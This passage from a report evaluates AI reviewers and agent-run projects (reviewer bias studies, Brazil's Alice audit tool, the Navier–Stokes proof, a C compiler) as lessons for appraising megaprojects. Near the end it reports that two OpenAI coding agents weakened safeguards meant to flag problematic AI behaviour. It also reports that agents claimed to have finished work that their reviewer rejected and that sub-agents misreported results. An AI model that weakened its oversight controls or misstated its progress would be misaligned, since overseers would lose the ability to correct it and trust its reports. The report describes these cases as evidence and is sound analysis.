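The usual advice is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 open models, which judged the same true and false claims. They express the share of false claims that both models accept as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares that each model accepts and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts a quarter of false claims, that change cuts the joint failures from 13 to 11 per cent. A reviewer from the same family that accepted a fifth of false claims instead of a quarter would do as well. In the experiment itself, the benefit was small and inconsistent, and with one of two methods of reading the models' internal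 states, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

Agreement between two models can therefore be weak evidence that a claim is true. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that needs no answer key. A ministry could ask each model, in separate sessions, whether the estuary tunnel will cost more than 1.3 billion and whether it will cost 1.3 billion or less. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one of them, and if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, as a sincere optimist would be.

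Using different models helps more when the task is to find faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by one model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 43 per cent of the errors, while one such review plus one by another model found 57 per cent. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original. Song also found that the records of the same-model reviews were incomplete, and excluded one run whose origin was doubtful.

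Diversity among reviewers is more useful when the funder has someone look into every objection than when the reviewers vote. If only one reviewer notices that the ground is wet, the others will outvote them, but a single objection would be enough to get the problem investigated.

The more often reviewers object to sound work, the more that approach costs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 AI reviewers on pairs of chip designs, one correct and one with a bug confirmed by simulation. They rarely missed the bug but often rejected the correct version. On the hardest pairs, the best reviewer judged both designs correctly only 77 per cent of the time.

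### What AI reviewers reward

A reviewer can also have a bias that a promoter can exploit. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, each in a confident and a hedged style without changing its content. Six AI reviewers scored the versions separately and consistently preferred the confident one.

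The hedged versions had about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, against 1.5 in the originals, so the reviewers may have marked them down for odd prose. Confidence might also be a fair clue in ordinary papers, if more confident human authors have stronger results. But an honest cost estimate needs a lot of hedging. A planner who writes that a tunnel will probably cost 1.3 billion, and could cost 2 billion if the ground is wet, may score worse with such a reviewer than one who just writes 1.3 billion.

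Models also favour work by models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers correct, against 67 per cent for a larger model from Meta. Yet on a version of the test with an answer key, the Meta model had scored higher, with 51 per cent against 41. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Shared errors explain at least part of it, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct.

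In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) had AI reviewers score AI-written papers alongside human papers on the same topics. The AI-written papers scored significantly higher, although the AI author had not run any experiments. To save money, the researchers had it predict its results, and capped the predicted gains at those in the matching human paper. In the 15 pairs with the widest gap in scores, people preferred the human paper 57 per cent of the time and the AI paper 33 per cent. With so few pairs this could be chance, but it doesn't support the AI reviewers' large preference for the AI papers.

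Two other studies suggest that general leniency explains much of this. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews of 60 papers written with AI help and 480 written without it. AI reviewers did not favor the papers written with AI help, but they rated both groups higher than human reviewers did. The gap was widest for weak papers, some of which the AI reviewers would have accepted and people would have rejected. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama contained phrases such as "highly recommend", compared with 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

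So AI reviewers were too strict with chips and too lenient with papers. Before using one at an approval gate, a ministry would need to test it on old business cases with known outcomes to learn whether it is too strict or too lenient. At a gate, being too lenient with weak proposals costs more than being too strict.

### Judging a plan before anyone carries it out

The closest test to reviewing a business case comes from AI safety research. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers scored AI-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one clearly beat the other and the experts felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the proposal the experts preferred 60 per cent of the time. Another expert would pick it an estimated 77 per cent of the time,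 or 83 per cent by a stricter comparison that covers only 50 of the pairs.

Because the test used 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The test compares models with experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. Before discussion, the experts agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. The human figure of 77 per cent applies to pairs that the researchers had selected for being clear-cut. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

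Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. Performance on such pairs matters more for public projects, where the choice may be between a tunnel, a bridge and a ferry for the same estuary.

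Plans written by AI may be harder to review. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with research that people went on to publish, and had experts review both blind. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a reviewer that rewards good presentation would overrate them.

**Work that can be checked**

Models judge research much better when they can try things out. In *TasteVal*, P-Zero Research (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, see the results and design more. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing power (an estimated 2.3-fold advantage, plausible range 1.2 to 4.4) and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, similarly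 reports that AI agents significantly reduced ten faults in other models, all of them measurable with public tests.

Computer-checked proofs are the extreme case. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before. Confident wording doesn't affect the result, and the program doesn't share the author's blind spots because it only applies fixed rules. People only have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they meant.

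*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI review of software similarly needs a fixed specification to check against, because AI-written tests tend to share the errors of AI-written code. Parts of a business case can be reviewed this way. A program can check that quantities times unit prices add up, that no two tasks need the same tunnelling machine in the same month, and that the reserve is as large as the record of similar projects suggests. With that last check, someone on HS2 would have had to explain why the reserve was so small.

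None of these checks would notice wrong quantities, and the tunnel's ground survey has no equivalent of a proof checker.

### Reading every tender

Brazil has used automated review on public spending since at least 2017. Its Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits federal spending, uses a tool called Alice, a Portuguese acronym for "analysis of tenders and notices". The comptroller general, the federal government's internal auditor, also uses a version of Alice. It collects new purchases from the federal procurement systems every day, checks each against a set of risks and sends red flags to auditors and managers (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022).

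The measured effects vary with what the agencies count.

| User and period | What Alice contributed to | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller general, up to 2022 | Suspension of purchases worth over 9.7 billion reais | Work paused |
| Court of Accounts, 2017–2020 | About 291 million reais of undue spending avoided | Money that might have been lost |
| Court of Accounts, April 2022 to February 2023 | Review of 95 IT tenders worth over 6 billion reais, with 42 messages sent | Auditors' activity |

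The figure of 291 million reais comes from a master's dissertation by Menezes (2022), based on the court's decisions and reports. Of the three figures, it is the closest to a measure of money saved, and it is much smaller than the value of the suspended purchases. The gap may be partly because the two figures come from different bodies and periods, but a suspended tender can also restart a month later at the same price with one clause changed. Menezes found that few officials were held to account for fraud or corruption as a result of the tool's findings.

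A newer version, described in TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), was in a pilot with eight organisations in November 2025 and analysed 1.5 million purchased items a month. At one minute per item, this would take people 25,000 hours a month, the work of about 150 full-time staff. The clearest advantage of AI review is that it can read everything, doesn't tire, and costs little enough to repeat whenever a document changes. The court also credits the pilot with a fourfold gain in productivity, but faster auditing doesn't necessarily make contracts cheaper.

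Alice flags tenders that depart from a reference standard. This suits overpriced laptops because the state has bought thousands of laptops to compare them with. A tunnel has few comparable purchases, and if its cost is underestimated, the low price may look like a bargain. Alice does have the advantage of flagging a purchase while it is still a tender, before a contract makes stopping expensive.

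### Information and the power to stop

An AI reviewer that reads a project's whole file is still limited to the information in it. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's chance of failure into the lowest chance achievable with the available information and the extra chance that comes from using that information badly. Reviewing the same reports can reduce only the extra chance, while going back to the source records can reduce both.

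In one example, a service centre has room for 11 of its 12 appointments. A reviewer can see from the plan that it is one place short, but fixing it requires searching the records for an outside provider who can take the twelfth customer. The records in this example are accurate, whereas a promoter's records may leave out the provider or the wet ground.

The same split explains why changing models does little to remove correlated errors. If two reviewers read the same ground survey, and it missed a fault in the rock, both their estimates will be wrong for the same reason, whoever trained them. A ministry with a fixed budget for checking the estuary tunnel may therefore gain more from two extra boreholes, drilled by someone the promoter didn't hire, than from ten more models. AI review could still help choose where to drill, because it can compare every borehole log with the design.

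Someone also has to act on what a reviewer finds. HS2's reviewers raised many warnings that nobody with authority followed up, and an AI system would add more of them. Brazil's tool has had effects because its flags go to auditors who can get a purchase suspended. An AI system that could stop work itself would not depend on others to act, but with the false-alarm rates seen in chip review, it would often halt sound projects. It is safer to let a flag trigger a smaller step, such as a new survey or a written answer from the project's owner within a month, and leave the decision to stop with a person.

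### People who sign off AI work

That person then has to check the AI system's work, and may stop doing so. Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

Academic peer review offers some field evidence, because reviewers answer to senior colleagues for what they submit. The ICLR conference forbade AI-generated reviews for 2026, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that detection software classified 21 per cent of that year's reviews as almost entirely AI-generated. In a sample of about 18,000 reviews, the AI-generated ones gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for those written by people. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that at least 15.8 per cent of ICLR's 2024 reviews involved AI help, and that such reviews went with higher acceptance rates for borderline papers, where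 a reviewer's judgment matters most.

These figures show that people used AI for work they had promised to do themselves, but not how carefully they read the AI text before submitting it. Lenient people may also be more likely to use AI. An experiment would have to assign AI drafts at random and count the errors that got through.

Suppose an AI reviewer handles 100 documents and makes a serious mistake on five. An official who reads every document and notices four in five mistakes leaves one uncorrected. An official who reads one document in five, just as carefully, leaves about four. Both sign all 100, so a board can't tell from the signatures how many documents each official read.

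A ministry could measure the difference by slipping files with known errors into the official's queue and counting how many the official sends back. *RTLReviewBench* found that AI reviewers miss real bugs more often than artificial ones, and the same may be true of people. Errors from finished projects, such as the known risk that Nalcor left out of the Muskrat Falls estimate, would make a harder test.

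## What has been observed in projects run mostly by AI agents

In 2026 AI agents solved a famous mathematical problem, wrote a compiler and a web browser, and carried out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. People set the goals and paid for the work, but the agents did most of the rest. These projects show what agents can finish, but they are weaker evidence about overruns, because a project can't overrun without a budget or schedule, and the sponsors mostly announced their projects after they had something to show.

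### The Navier–Stokes effort

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published the proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

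The effort began on 1 September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that includes Navier–Stokes. They put groups of agents to work on every open problem in the set and on some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle an easier question, about fluids without friction. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the new result. They also passed ideas between groups and switched to an improved version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. Translating it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, took another 17 hours.

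The agents did the mathematics, while people chose the problems and allocated the computing power. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes autonomous agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. A ministry, too, chooses projects and allocates resources among them, but OpenAI could drop the other problems within days because it had not promised anyone a solution.

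*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". They gave that figure after the work was done, and OpenAI's account includes no budget or deadline, so outsiders cannot calculate an overrun.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. If cost is proportional to tokens, the whole effort cost about 2.3 times as much as the Navier–Stokes work. A funder who used the Navier–Stokes figure to budget for a similar effort would have less than half the money needed, although some of the difference paid for the frictionless result.

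The 88 hours also don't include earlier work by others. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent about a year on a related approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using that company's models. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of this work before its release, but the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about it. Knowing that someone has probably just solved a hard problem helps in deciding what to attempt, and future projects may not have that help.

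### Software built by teams of agents

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports a cost of $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents worked for two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

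That is a demanding test because Linux is large and its developers didn't write it to suit the agents' compiler. Chris Lattner, an outside expert who has created several widely used compilers and languages, also reviewed the code. As quoted by Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, he called it "a competent textbook implementation", the sort a strong undergraduate team might write.

The evidence about the web browser is less clear. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, reports that hundreds of agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code, but the line count doesn't show how well the browser works. According to Fortune (2026), some agents planned, others wrote code and others judged the results, without human guidance. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with the engineer behind the project, refers to thousands of agents, which may include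 every agent that took part at any time.

Cursor's agents also converted the code of the company's own product from one software framework to another, which took over three weeks and involved 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new code passed the company's automatic checks, but Cursor said it still needed careful review. The three weeks therefore do not include that review, which people have to do.

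Carlini and Cursor described these builds after the agents had done the work. If ten companies attempted something similar and only the three that succeeded published, the public record would show three successes out of three. This is the selection effect in reverse, because AI-run projects become known when their results look good.

### An agent in charge of a shop

Running a business, unlike building software, tests how an agent deals with people who want its money. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work. This project did have a baseline, because the shop opened with a known sum of cash, and the shop ended with less. The model sold some items below cost, and customers talked it into discounts.

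The model was several generations older than today's, and a few dozen playful office workers are very different from a construction firm. But an agent with authority over a tunnel's budget would face contractors who earn part of their income from claims for extra payment.

### Two research projects with a budget

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the budget and deadline before the work began. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had 120 hours, 3,000 dollars for model use and separate credits for processors. They worked on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables has shifted from what a model expects. The original authors then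 graded the agents' papers. Grading them this way avoids a problem with sending AI-written papers to ordinary conferences, where a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances.

The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected errors the agents couldn't resolve, but the agents fixed nearly every fault in their computing environments. But the original authors rejected both papers. A later run gave the question about data shifts to GPT-5.6 Sol.

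| Run | Share of the 3,000 dollars spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on personas | Just over a third | Rejected, 2 out of 6 |
| Opus 4.8 on data shifts | 41 per cent | Rejected, 1 out of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on data shifts | All of it, in just over two of the six days | No new contribution |

The Opus projects came in about 60 per cent under budget, which would rank them among the best performers in any database of cost overruns, but neither delivered what its funder wanted. Both agents reported that they had finished before the deadline, although their own AI reviewer still recommended rejection. The researchers then gave them another 24 hours. The researchers had set the budget with the original authors' help, so the runs show how agents spend a budget but not how well they estimate one.

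**The gate and the reviewers**

Kirgis and colleagues required an agent to explore the question for 48 hours before it started writing, unless a sub-agent rated the exploration as sufficient. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On a public project, the equivalent would be a requirement that the promoter's own staff could waive.

Each agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Something similar happened on HS2, where ratings and caveats piled up while the plan stayed the same. The AI reviewers' verdicts are weak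 evidence of their skill, however, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they had spent little, could start again with a clean copy of themselves and had promised nobody a particular method. The agent working on data shifts had more than 100 hours left when it discarded the last of its six approaches. Lock-in on megaprojects has economic causes, but the agents' behaviour resembles the kind of lock-in that comes from not looking for alternatives.

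Unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not overstate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or distorted experiments to make their results look better. Sub-agents misreported results five times, and the agent in charge caught the error each time because the researchers had told it to check its sub-agents' work. This is modest evidence that a reviewer using the same model can catch errors when it can check the records.

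The study covers only two questions. The graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team is known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclosed this and published what records they could. The study used older models, so current ones may already do better.

In a separate project, agents chose their own research questions and carried the work through to finished papers. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave the five papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop but put them below the standard of a main conference. No human scored them, and AI reviewers tend to be lenient, so the papers may be weaker than these ratings suggest.

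### Tasks that agents finish unaided

Most AI work is smaller than a project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Time the task would take a person | Finished without human help, March | Finished without human help, October |
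|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Four to eight hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These are OpenAI's figures about its own systems, and it benefits from reporting progress. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they now hand over only tasks they have learned suit agents, the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't improved. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had still stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

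The success of a project made of such tasks would depend on being able to retry failed ones. Suppose the project has ten tasks in a row, and an agent succeeds at each with a probability of 0.46. The chance of completing all ten on the first attempt is about 1 in 2,400. If a reliable test reveals each failure and the agent can try again, the project needs about 22 attempts on average and is almost certain to finish. This retry estimate is optimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent, and an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

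The cost of these agents is also hard to budget for. The median OpenAI researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, so a team that had budgeted for October at September's rate would have overrun by the same percentage. Part of the rise may reflect extra work or a switch to more expensive models, but the team would still have had to pay for it.

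Anthropic has a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is close to an AI-run project on a small scale. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the figure, so the figure has the same weakness as a British project rating given by the project's own senior responsible owner.

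### How these projects differ from megaprojects

| Feature | AI-run software and research | Megaprojects |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Days or weeks | Often ten years or more |
| Repeatable parts | Thousands of similar sessions | Some, but ground and neighbours differ |
| Restarting | Costs the computing already used | Rarely practical once digging starts |
| Checking results | Tests and proofs for much of the work, judgement for the rest | Final costs and benefits appear years later |
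| Irreversible spending | Little, since the sponsor pays as it goes | Most of the budget, once the main contracts are signed |
| Public commitment | Often none before the result | Often a price and a date before the design |

The largest practical difference is that a sponsor can run the same AI project several times but can dig a particular tunnel only once. Ten attempts at the C compiler would have cost about 200,000 dollars and shown how widely its cost varies, and the sponsor could have used them as a reference class. Reference class forecasting should therefore work better for AI-run software than for most public works, as long as the sponsor keeps the failed runs in the records.

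Agents may learn less from repetition than those records allow. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a set of invented recurring tasks, each with two tools, one of which had a clearly more reliable record. When the better tool failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson for the next run. A fresh copy that read the lesson and the full record picked the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. The rate fell to 3.1 per cent when the models wrote lessons under the same instructions after both successes and failures, with the option to recommend no change. Estimates based on logged costs avoid this problem because they don't depend on an agent's account of what went wrong.

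Because restarting is cheap, late reviews are also more useful on these projects than on a tunnel. If someone had found the compiler useless on its last day, the sponsor would have lost 20,000 dollars and could have begun again, so a reviewer can wait for working code and test it. Some results are harder to check than the Navier–Stokes proof. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on 6 October, with formal versions of many, but not all, of the proofs. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The correction was quick and cheap, but correcting a tunnel designed on the faulty result would have been slow and expensive.

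Software loses these advantages once people depend on it. A live tax or health system holds records that its owner can't easily restore, and public IT projects have some of the most extreme overruns on record. Agents can also damage the controls on a project, whereas HS2's contractors could withhold information from auditors but couldn't edit the auditors' software. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

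Some lessons from megaprojects apply almost unchanged to AI-run software and research. A sponsor should record a budget and a definition of success before work starts, correct the estimates with past results, and give someone outside the project the power to order a fresh start. Other lessons, such as doing checks before the main commitment and having someone independent collect facts about the site, matter mainly for construction and for systems about to go live. A price that a minister gives early on also matters less when the sponsor can drop the project next week and lose little.

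### Agents on construction projects

There is much less evidence from construction. *AI Across the Industrial Project Value Chain* (Lagutin, 2026) reviews 118 publications on AI in industrial projects, of which 21 are mainly about construction and only six about design and engineering. In one example, an AI agent that checked the quality of a construction schedule matched many of the experts' findings and took less time than they did. Other systems draft schedules from documents that describe the work. Lagutin treats the number of publications as a sign of attention, not of economic results.

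Lagutin finds an emerging approach that gives agents limited tasks. They may detect problems, compare options and make forecasts, while people authorise action and remain responsible for it. One reason is that an agent may retrieve the wrong version of a drawing or summarise an instruction that nobody approved. Another is that different contractors may control the data the agent relies on and use them in disputes.

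Within those limits, agents could still shorten what Lagutin calls control latency, the time between a problem arising and reliable evidence reaching someone who can act on it. Such delays were a large part of what went wrong at HS2. But shortening them would not show how an agent would behave if it could approve payments and settle contractors' claims. Of the projects described here, only the office shop tested anything similar.
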